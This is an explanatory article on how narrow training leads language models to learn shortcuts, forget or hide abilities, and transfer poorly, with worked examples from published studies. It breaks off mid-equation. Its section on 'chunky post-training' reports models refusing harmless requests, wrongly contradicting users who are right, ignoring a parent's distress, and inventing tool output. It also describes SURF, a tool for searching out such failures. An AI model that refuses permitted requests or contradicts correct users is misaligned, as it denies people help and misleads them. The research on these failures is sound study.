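# How narrow and repeated training specialises AI models, and what transfers to new situations

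## What narrow training is and what counts as transfer

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers train it by running it on examples and adjusting its weights, the large set of numbers its behaviour depends on. Narrow training uses data that vary little in at least one respect: the subject, the format, the number of distinct texts, or the tasks that earn a reward. It often produces high scores on more material of the same kind. Transfer is the effect that training on one set of tasks has on performance in others. It can be positive, negative or absent.

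The training distribution is the range of inputs and tasks from which the training data come. For a model trained on school arithmetic problems, this includes the length of the problems, the size of the numbers and the settings of the stories. It also includes unplanned patterns, such as the word "left" appearing mostly in subtraction problems. A test is out of distribution if it differs from the training data in a stated way, such as in wording, task or difficulty. The difference has to be stated because nearly every test resembles the training data in some ways and differs from it in others.

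### The stages of training

Developers train language models in stages, each with its own distribution. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of general text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with stray facts about governors, deadlines and the calendar. A model with further training gave his name and dates in office, then stopped.

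That further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict example answers word by word. Many developers then add preference tuning, which pushes the model towards the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each complete answer is called a rollout and may include a chain of thought, the written reasoning before the final answer.

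In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of one such pipeline. They pre-trained their base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to teach them to handle long documents. The version that reasons step by step then went through SFT, preference tuning and RL. The order is not fixed, and the team also ran RL directly on the base model.

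Narrow fine-tuning almost always starts from a model that has already been trained on a very broad range of text. For a model fine-tuned only on mathematics, a coding test is out of distribution relative to the fine-tuning data, but the pre-training data contained plenty of code. When such a model improves at coding, it may have drawn on abilities it already had.

An epoch is one pass over the whole training set. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on 20,480 mathematics examples in batches of 256, adjusting the weights once per batch. One epoch therefore took 80 adjustments, and their standard run of eight epochs took 640.

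### The two training objectives

SFT minimises a loss, a number that shrinks as the model gives the supplied answer more probability. For a prompt $x$ and a supplied answer made up of tokens $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T$, *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) writes it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $y^*_{<t}$ is the answer's tokens before position $t$. Pre-training applies the same formula to all the text. In SFT, as Lambert explains, developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so the model learns to produce answers rather than questions.

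A training example might pair the prompt "Ann has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many has she?" with the answer "7 apples", counted as two tokens. If the model gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.8, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.8 \approx 0.92$. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.16. The reply "seven" would be just as correct, but making it more likely would not lower the loss, which depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in the supplied answer. The loss also falls by the same amount whether the model adds the two numbers or has memorised the text.

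RL replaces the supplied answer with a score. The usual objective is expected reward, less a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ over prompts from the data set $\mathcal{D}$ and answers from the model $\pi$. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before RL, and a larger $\beta$ penalises $\pi$ more for diverging from it.

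Suppose the starting model solves the apple problem in half of its rollouts, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. On reward alone, the best share of right answers is 100%. With $\beta = 1$ the best compromise is about 73%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is above 99.9%. These figures follow from the exact solution that Lambert derives,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

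where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. RL, in other words, multiplies the probability that each answer already had, and by more when the reward is higher. An answer that starts at zero stays at zero. In practice a model rarely rules an answer out completely, but an answer too rare to turn up in any rollout earns no reward either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, makes the same point: training of this kind reshapes the attempts a model already makes.

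### Four ways for data to be narrow

Data sets can be narrow in quite different ways. The table lists four hypothetical ways to teach a model arithmetic word problems, each narrow in only one respect. The first three could be used for either SFT or RL, but the fourth requires a reward.

| Narrow in | What the model trains on | What still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 100,000 different arithmetic problems and nothing else | Wording; texts; tasks (solving, checking a solution, explaining a mistake) |
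| Format or wording | 100,000 questions on arithmetic, history and chemistry, all in one fixed two-sentence pattern | Subject; texts; tasks |
| Number of distinct texts | 200 texts on many subjects and in many formats, each shown 500 times | Subject; format; tasks |
| Rewarded tasks | 100,000 freely worded prompts about shopping, medicine and sport, with a reward only for the right final number | Subject; wording; texts |

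Real data sets tend to be narrow in several respects at once. Ren and colleagues built one from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so the subject, format and task all stayed the same. Experiments can still separate these respects. In another comparison, the same team trained one model on about 2,500 examples for eight epochs and another on about 20,000 examples for one epoch. Batch sizes were equal and each model was adjusted 640 times, so the two received the same amount of training and differed only in the number of distinct texts.

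Narrow reward is easiest to see in the RL runs that Ettinger and colleagues started from their base model. They rewarded mathematics in one run, code in another, following precise instructions in a third, and a mixture in others. The final RL stage of Tülu 3, an earlier open model, used only mathematics prompts, according to Lambert, though the model's SFT stage had covered a wide range of tasks.

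### Why a high held-out score is not enough

The standard check on a trained model is a held-out test, in which developers split the data at random, train on one part and test on the other. A model that has only memorised the training examples will fail, but the test cannot show which rule a successful model has learned.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small neural network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: judge by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, its performance fell to random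 guessing, because it had learned to go by position.

A larger held-out set would not have helped. If two rules give the same answer on every input the training distribution can produce, they get the same score on every sample from it. A random split carries each coincidence in the training data into the test set.

The same ambiguity arises with the arithmetic model. If every training problem containing "left" calls for subtraction, a model could solve them all by subtracting whenever that word appears, and it would score perfectly on held-out problems. But it would fail on "Ann ate 2 apples and has 3 left. How many did she have at first?" This rule is a heuristic, meaning it gives right answers on a limited range of inputs without computing what the task requires in general. It is also a shortcut, a heuristic relying on a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in the training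 data but not elsewhere. A memorised table of small sums is a heuristic, because it fails on large numbers, but not a shortcut, because it does not rely on an accidental cue.

A test can distinguish between rules a model might have learned only if those rules give different answers on it. For example, varying the size of the stars and moons would reveal a model that counts pixels, but a model that relies on position would still pass. The claim that a model "generalises out of distribution" is therefore incomplete without a description of how the test differs from training.

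### Near and far transfer

Transfer is near if the training and test tasks have much in common, and far if they have little in common. For the arithmetic model, problems set in a new kind of story would test near transfer, and repairing a computer program would test far transfer. The terms come from psychology and education, where the taxonomy of Barnett and Ceci (2002) is often cited. *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026) adopts that taxonomy for AI systems. Some recent work on models, such as *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026), uses a graded scale instead of the two categories.

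Far transfer is hard to produce in people too. *Two Approaches for Programming Education in the Domain of Graphics* (2025), an experiment on teaching programming, tested only for near transfer, by asking learners about programs with the same structure as the ones taught but on a different subject. The researchers thought far transfer was too much to expect from a short course. The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) says that laboratory attempts to show either kind of transfer have had limited success. These findings complicate the comparison when researchers such as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, say that models generalise worse than people.

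Distance also depends partly on the experimenter's judgment. The same review warns that a feature the researcher regards as superficial may be something more complex to the learner. The problem is worse with models, because two tasks that look unrelated to a person may both reward the same habit, such as checking an intermediate result.

### Three outcomes behind one low score

A model may do badly on another task after narrow training for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies.

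A model may fail in a new situation because it never learned a general rule, rather than because it lost one. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes language models trained on sentences that fit two grammatical rules equally well, one based on word order and the other on sentence structure. On a test where only the structural rule gives the right answer, the models scored between 51.1% and 56.0%, with chance at 50%, so they had never learned that rule.

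Or the model may have lost older abilities while learning the new material, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a model facts about invented people and then fine-tuned it on facts about new ones. They did not use replay, which mixes some earlier training data into a later stage. When the answers to the new facts covered the same range as the old answers, recall of the old facts declined slowly and steadily as the model learned the new ones.

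Finally, the model may keep an ability but stop using it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 adjustments, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the model had lost the facts, they briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining did not include the facts being tested, so a model that had lost them should have scored near zero. Even when they did this after all the training on new people, the model scored about 96%.

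A change of prompt can also sometimes restore an ability that seemed lost, without retraining. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that, after learning to sort questions by topic, answered "Health and Wellness" to a problem about whether one sentence follows from another. It gave the correct answer again when the researchers added a meaningless string of characters to the instruction. This is weaker evidence than the retraining experiment, because the researchers found the string by searching for one that would produce a target output. The string may therefore have steered the model towards the answer as well as restoring an ability it still had.

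A model can also lose some knowledge and stop using knowledge it still has in the same training run. When Palit and colleagues chose new facts whose answers overlapped with only one group of the old ones, recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered even though those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. Their explanation is that learning the new facts first shifts the model's internal representations of all the old facts in a common direction, which hides them but leaves their positions relative to one another almost intact. Later training reverses the shift, while small changes specific to each fact accumulate and do lasting damage. Subtracting the common shift from the trained model removed the collapse. Someone who measured accuracy only during the collapse would have concluded that the facts had been erased. Most of this evidence concerns the recall of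 invented facts, where researchers know exactly what a model was taught. It is less certain that skills such as reasoning become hidden and return in the same way.

Published comparisons often don't distinguish between these outcomes. Ren and colleagues note that many studies comparing SFT with RL measure whether a model keeps its existing abilities, not whether it gains new ones that carry over. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) uses "OOD", the usual abbreviation for out of distribution, to mean general abilities from pre-training that the fine-tuning did not target. A drop on that measure may mean that the model has lost those abilities or is not using them, but it doesn't show whether the model learned a general rule for the task it was trained on. Finding that out requires testing the model on cases of the same task where a general rule and the likely heuristics give different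 answers.

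## Why narrow data leads a model to the wrong rule

Narrow data fit many rules equally well. If several rules give the right answer on every training example, the training procedure determines which one a model learns. In the stars-and-moons experiment, shape and position both predicted the label perfectly, and the network learned position.

Geirhos and colleagues also give the practical example of a system for detecting pneumonia in X-ray scans. It did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. It could then use that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make reasonably good predictions, having learned little about pneumonia itself.

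Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts to the data and to the way a model combines features. The data make shortcuts possible because most photographs of cows also show grass, and a larger collection of such photographs will have the same pattern. A model that only has to tell categories apart can use any feature that separates them and ignore the others. Standard image classifiers, for example, label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant.

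The feature a model uses depends on its inductive bias, the set of assumptions that make some rules easier to learn than others. These assumptions come from the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Changing the architecture, loss or optimiser can change the rule the model learns, even if the data stay the same. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a picture, could not have used position to separate the stars from the moons.

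### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Researchers had used it to explain why neural networks generalise as well as they do, since a simple rule is less able to fit noise. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also produce shortcuts.

The team defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate two classes as accurately as that feature allows, with fewer cuts meaning a simpler feature. If a feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, one cut separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, separating them takes four cuts. The team then built data sets with one single-cut feature and many banded features. Every feature predicted the label perfectly by itself.

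To find out which features a trained network relied on, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples so that it carried no information about the label. Shuffling the single-cut feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling the banded features made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The networks were able to learn the banded features, because when the researchers removed the single-cut feature and trained again on the same number of examples, the networks learned them and reached 100% accuracy.

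The team found the same result with images. They joined handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles.

In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data from the same distribution. Tuning the learning rate and other settings did not change this. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy even when the training and test data have the same distribution.

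These data sets were artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used such data because features are hard to define in other data. They define the bias rigorously, but only for small networks with one hidden layer. There is some evidence of the bias in larger networks. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites work in which transformers, the architecture behind current language models, showed a stronger simplicity bias than the older LSTM networks. The bias also depends on the optimiser. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a simplified version of the optimiser Muon removes the bias in two basic kinds of network, where ordinary gradient descent learns one component at a time.

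### A worked example with two features

A model with two weights is enough to show how training can settle on a shortcut. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. Each training input has a true feature, $x_1 = 0.5y$, and a shortcut feature, $x_2 = 2y$. The model computes the score

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

and answers $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative.

Any weights with $0.5w_1 + 2w_2 > 0$ get every training example right. Half of all possible directions for $(w_1, w_2)$ meet this condition. If the shortcut later flips sign, the weights must also satisfy $0.5w_1 - 2w_2 > 0$, and only about 16% of the directions that fit the training data do. Nothing in the training examples favours those directions over the others.

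Suppose training uses the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-ys})$, which is the SFT loss for a choice between two answers. Gradient descent then changes the weights in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{ys}}\; y\,(x_1, x_2) \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{ys}}\,(0.5,\ 2).$$

Every example moves the weights in the same direction at every step, so weights that start at zero remain some multiple $c$ of $(0.5, 2)$. On an ordinary example, $ys = c(0.25 + 4)$ and the answer is right, but when the shortcut flips, $ys = c(0.25 - 4)$ and the answer is wrong, however long the model has trained.

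The shortcut is four times as large as the true feature but contributes sixteen times as much to the score, because its size counts twice. A larger feature makes its weight grow faster and then multiplies that weight. Dividing the shortcut by eight before training would not change the information in the data, but the score after a flip would then be proportional to $0.25 - 0.0625$, and the answer would be right.

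The fraction $1/(1+e^{ys})$ also slows learning as the model becomes more confident. It starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.014 by the time $c$ reaches 1, when learning has nearly stopped for both features. The true feature's weight is then 0.5, whereas without the shortcut it would have reached about 2.7 in the same training time. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this kind of effect, in which features that a network learns quickly use up the training signal that other features would need.

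In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this for very wide networks, which behave approximately like linear models. Under their assumptions, strengthening one of two coupled features weakens the trained network's response to the other. Their example is a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network can predict every move by following the arrows. The games still contain the information needed to learn chess, but once the network has brought the loss near zero by following the arrows, almost no gradient is left to learn chess from.

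They also trained networks to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. A standard network was right 94.6% of the time on average, but only 40.4% of the time on blond men. The team then added a penalty that keeps the network's scores from growing too large, so that the gradient doesn't vanish as soon as the network learns one feature. Accuracy on blond men rose to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell to 91.6%.

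A similar penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on coloured digits when the link between colour and label was reversed between training and test. The team chose the penalty's settings for this task using the test condition, as they did for the methods they compared it with. The result is therefore good evidence that the network could learn the digits' shapes from the training data, but weaker evidence that a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut would find the right settings.

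### When a few examples contradict the shortcut

Real data often contain exceptions, such as a cow on a beach. We can add exceptions to the two-feature example by making the shortcut point the wrong way in a share $q$ of the training examples. In ordinary examples, the true feature contributes $a = 0.5w_1$ to the correct answer and the shortcut contributes $b = 2w_2$, so $ys = a + b$. In flipped examples, the shortcut counts against the correct answer, so $ys = a - b$.

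Ordinary examples push $b$ up and flipped ones push it down. The two pushes balance when

$$\frac{1-q}{1+e^{a+b}} \;=\; \frac{q}{1+e^{a-b}}.$$

Early in training, the true feature still contributes almost nothing. Setting $a = 0$ gives

$$b = \ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

For $q = 10\%$ this is 2.2, and for $q = 1\%$ it is 4.6. A score of 4.6 corresponds to a probability of 99%, which is how often the shortcut is right in that case. Measured by the loss, the model is making the best possible use of the shortcut.

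Flipped cases stay wrong until $a$ exceeds $b$, which takes a long time. With $q = 1\%$ and $b$ near 4.6, the push on the true feature is about 25 times weaker than at the start, and half of it comes from the 1% of examples that are flipped. If both weights start at zero and training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, the shortcut's contribution passes 3 after about 7 units of training time. The true feature overtakes it only after about 600 units, when both contributions are near 2.7. For most of that period, the model gets 99% of the training examples right and every flipped one wrong.

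Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed nearly the same set-up. With unlimited training, a linear model would stop relying on the shortcut altogether. But they proved that the shortcut's contribution relative to the true feature's shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. Their upper bound on this ratio grows with $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and squaring the training time only halves the bound.

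They then tested whether unequal numbers of copies could cause the problem in neural networks. They made two versions of each image in a set, one in which an added feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. In a second data set, they duplicated the agreeing versions until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on the second set relied more heavily on the added feature, even though the set contained no new images. Repeating part of a data set can therefore create a shortcut that would not exist if each example appeared only once.

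Longer training doesn't always help, because a model can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut instead of learning the right rule. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. Each had a feature that determined the label, a shortcut ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. The model got every training example right. Even after 50,000 epochs, it scored below 40% on a test where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

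The noise made this possible because it had so many random features that each exception had a nearly unique pattern, and the model could correct its answer by attaching weights to that pattern. Training of this kind tends towards the smallest weights that classify every example with some room to spare. The team proved that, when the shortcut is strong and large enough and there are enough noise features, using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions takes smaller weights than any solution that relies more on the true feature. The shortcut makes a model much more confident on ordinary cases than on exceptions, so a loss that encourages equally confident answers on all examples works against it. Such a loss reduced the problem in several vision and language tasks.

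Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a more general account of when exceptions are numerous enough to matter. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For a rule $p$ and $N$ examples, the expected cost is

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

apart from a constant that is the same for every rule. $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions, compared with the best possible ones.

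Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs an extra 0.1 bits per example to correct its errors, while the general rule takes 1,000 bits and needs no corrections. The shortcut uses fewer bits in total up to 9,000 examples, and the general rule uses fewer after that. But if the data are so narrow that the shortcut never fails, it needs no corrections either, and it will use fewer bits however many such examples are added. More varied data increase the bits the shortcut needs, though the number of distinct tasks required before the general rule uses fewer depends on which rules are competing.

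The theory also predicts that more data can sometimes do harm. With enough examples, it can become worthwhile for a model to learn a complicated rule that identifies an example's source and uses the patterns of that source. Marty and colleagues built a test using handwritten digits with both a simple shortcut (colour) and a complicated one (a large set of source-specific watermarks). They report that neural networks moved from one kind of rule to another in the order the theory predicted.

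### Chunky post-training

Most of this work used small networks and tasks with a single right answer. Language models must also learn when to use a behaviour, such as writing code, refusing a request or correcting the user. After pre-training, developers teach these behaviours with many separately made data sets. Murray, Qi and colleagues argue in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) that assembling data this way produces shortcuts of its own.

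A data set for teaching code might contain unusually formal prompts or follow one fixed template. If formal wording rarely appears elsewhere in the training mixture, the model can learn to treat it as a signal for code, which nobody intended. The data include examples of when a behaviour should occur but few of where it should stop. Murray and colleagues call the separate data sets in the mixture "chunks" and the resulting problem "chunky post-training".

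In the simplest example, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was asked whether 5+8=13. It said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When a parent said they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 could treat the message as a riddle. Correcting errors and solving riddles are both useful, but here the models did so in response to the wrong prompts.

#### Searching for failures with SURF

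Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF to find such cases without access to a model's weights or training data. It starts with a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a large pool of attributes that a prompt might have. An attribute can describe a prompt's topic, language or form, for example that it asks for a yes or no.

In each round, SURF samples up to five attributes at a time, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. The model under test answers, and another language model scores how badly the answer fails, from 0 to 100. Scores above 70 are meant to mark clear failures. SURF keeps the highest-scoring cases and gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the saved cases it appears in. For example, an attribute found in two saved cases that scored 80 and 90 gets a weight of 170. SURF samples attributes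 with higher weights more often in the next round. A typical run generates 360 prompts per round for up to 20 rounds, with about 15 runs in parallel.

The table gives the percentage of 75 final outputs that counted as failures for each model and behaviour. "Analysis" means concentrating on a problem while ignoring other needs, such as the user's distress. "Rebuttal" means wrongly contradicting the user.

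| Model | Refusal of harmless requests | Rebuttal | Analysis | Unneeded code | Unneeded maths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

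These percentages come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. A value of 100 means SURF could fill its final list with harmless requests that the model refused, not that the model refuses every harmless request. A value of 0 may mean the model has no such problem or that the search missed it. Comparisons between models are uncertain for the same reason, and newer models have replaced several of those in the table.

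The failures were repeatable, however. The team took the 45 highest-scoring prompts from each of nine searches, wrote 20 variations of each and sampled 100 answers to each variation. Except in the mathematics search, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording the prompts lowered it only slightly. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the long instructions that precede a conversation in its products, greatly reduced the failures in Claude models but did not eliminate them.

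Some triggers were reliable but depended on the exact wording. In 20 trials of each wording, Haiku 4.5 always answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Isn't 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wordings that caused the error, and they could not trace it to its source because Anthropic's training data are not public.

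#### Tracing failures to the data with TURF

They could do this for Tülu 3 because its developers released all of its training data. A second tool, TURF, traces a failed answer back to the training data. A language model first describes the answer's features and picks out those most responsible for the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples". TURF then finds the 1,000 most similar features among the answers in the SFT data and looks at the prompts for those answers. If the prompt that led to the failed answer shares a feature with many of these prompts, TURF reports that feature as the likely trigger.

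In one case, elaborate, formal vocabulary triggered unwanted code. Such vocabulary appeared in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding data set. In another case, only 220 of 940,000 prompts trained the model to name the research institute Ai2 as its maker, and it sometimes named Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models too.

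A match of this kind is only a correlation, so the team changed the style of test questions while keeping their content. One of Tülu 3's mathematics sets contained many prompts in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the set's answers used a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to that tool and can only make up the tool's output. When the team added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions, the model tried to use the tool 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

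They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for very short answers. The model's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, changed very little, so the new style probably did not just make the questions harder. A benchmark score can therefore depend on whether the questions happen to resemble one of a model's training sets.

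#### Changing the data to test the cause

The strongest evidence comes from retraining models on different data. Tülu 3's training data includes about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them ask when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

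When Murray and colleagues removed examples of this form, the new models rejected fewer true claims. Adding examples in which the model accepted a true claim had the same effect. Removing the whole set of 11,000 lowered the rejection rate for true claims further, which suggests that the other prompts in the set had also made the models more likely to disagree in general. The models in that comparison still rejected over 90% of false claims, so they had not simply started accepting everything.

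An even cleaner test used a harmless phrase, "I hope it is correct", that Tülu 3 often puts at the end of its answers to two-part mathematics problems. The phrase also ends 93% of the answers to such problems in its training data, over 100,000 examples in all. Models trained without the phrase never produced it. Models trained on a mix of answers with and without it produced it at intermediate rates, so they had learned roughly how often it occurs, as expected from the SFT loss.

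The rule about inventions also weakened when any earlier exchange came before the question. Tülu 3 became less likely to reject a true claim, even if it had rejected a claim in that exchange. The training examples were short, single questions, and Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the behaviour mainly for prompts like those.

Later preference tuning and RL strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, and the team could not predict which. The habits also appeared in all three sizes of Tülu 3, from 8 billion to 405 billion weights. However, the experiments that changed the data did not repeat the full RL stage, so they show what the SFT data caused but not how strong the effect would be in a finished model.

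### When a heuristic is good enough

Some researchers object to treating every heuristic as a defect. In *Why we need biased AI*, Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) draw on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others, who argue that human heuristics are adapted to the environments in which people use them. On this view, a heuristic becomes a problem when the environment changes or an experiment removes the regularity it depends on. For example, recognising cows by the grass around them is a sensible rule for a model as long as the cows it is shown are in fields.

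A simple rule that ignores some of the evidence can predict better than a complicated one that fits the noise in a small data set. Fabi and Hagendorff cite the prediction of infectious diseases as an example. Pezeshki and colleagues say gradient starvation can protect a network from overfitting if the features it learned first still hold in the test data. In the theory of Marty and colleagues, simplicity bias can keep a model from learning complicated patterns specific to particular data sources.

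This argument is strongest for forecasting, where data are scarce and nobody knows the true rule. It is weaker for arithmetic, where an exact rule exists and ignoring part of the problem doesn't make a heuristic more accurate. Training also doesn't necessarily find the heuristic that best suits its environment. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained relied on a feature that was right 95% of the time instead of others that were always right, and did worse on new examples from the same distribution.

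The argument also depends on the environment. In Tülu 3's SFT data, formal vocabulary often goes with a request for code, so a model that only had to predict those data would do well to use this shortcut. But people who write formally to a deployed model may want anything. Whether the shortcut is reasonable then depends on how closely their prompts resemble the data sets the developers happened to combine.

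## What the learned heuristics look like inside a model

Changing a test can show that a model has not learned the general rule, but not which rule it uses instead. To find out, some researchers trace which parts of the network produce an answer. Others fine-tune the model on a little new data and study how it extrapolates.

### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch using only solutions to this puzzle. Each training text gives the starting board as 16 symbols, lists the tile that moves at each step, and ends with a full stop. A fixed algorithm, the "teacher", supplied the solutions to a million random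 boards.

The model solved all but two of 3,000 new random boards, and on 2,996 of them it played exactly the teacher's moves. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to output a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

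Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards probably include none. Every training solution passes through a board one move from the end, but the model saw such a board only after a long list of moves, never as a starting board. A model that worked out the current position and chose its move from that alone would choose the same way whether the board came at the start or after many moves. This model's choices must therefore also depend on something else, though its mistakes do not show what.

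### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the internals of four general language models, including Llama 3 8B, to see how they solve short arithmetic problems. The researchers gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with no examples and no room for written working, and kept only the prompts that the models answered correctly.

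#### Finding the circuit

The researchers first looked for the circuit, a small set of connected components that does the computation. The two main kinds of component in a transformer are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single position.

To find out which components mattered, the team used activation patching. They ran the model on a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded its activations, the numbers that each component puts out. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", but replaced one component's activation with the recorded one. If the component matters, the answer should shift from 158 towards 38. They measured the shift as

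$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38)-P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158)-P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right],$$

where $P$ is a probability before the replacement and $P^*$ the probability after it. For example, if the probability of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and that of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the effect is $(2 + 1)/2 = 1.5$.

Only a few attention heads had a large effect, and each copied one of the numbers or the operator to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produced the answer there. To test the circuit, the team replaced the activations of everything outside it with their averages. With only the circuit intact, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer.

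#### What the neurons do

An MLP is made up of thousands of neurons. Its output at one position is

$$h = \sum_n a_n v_n,$$

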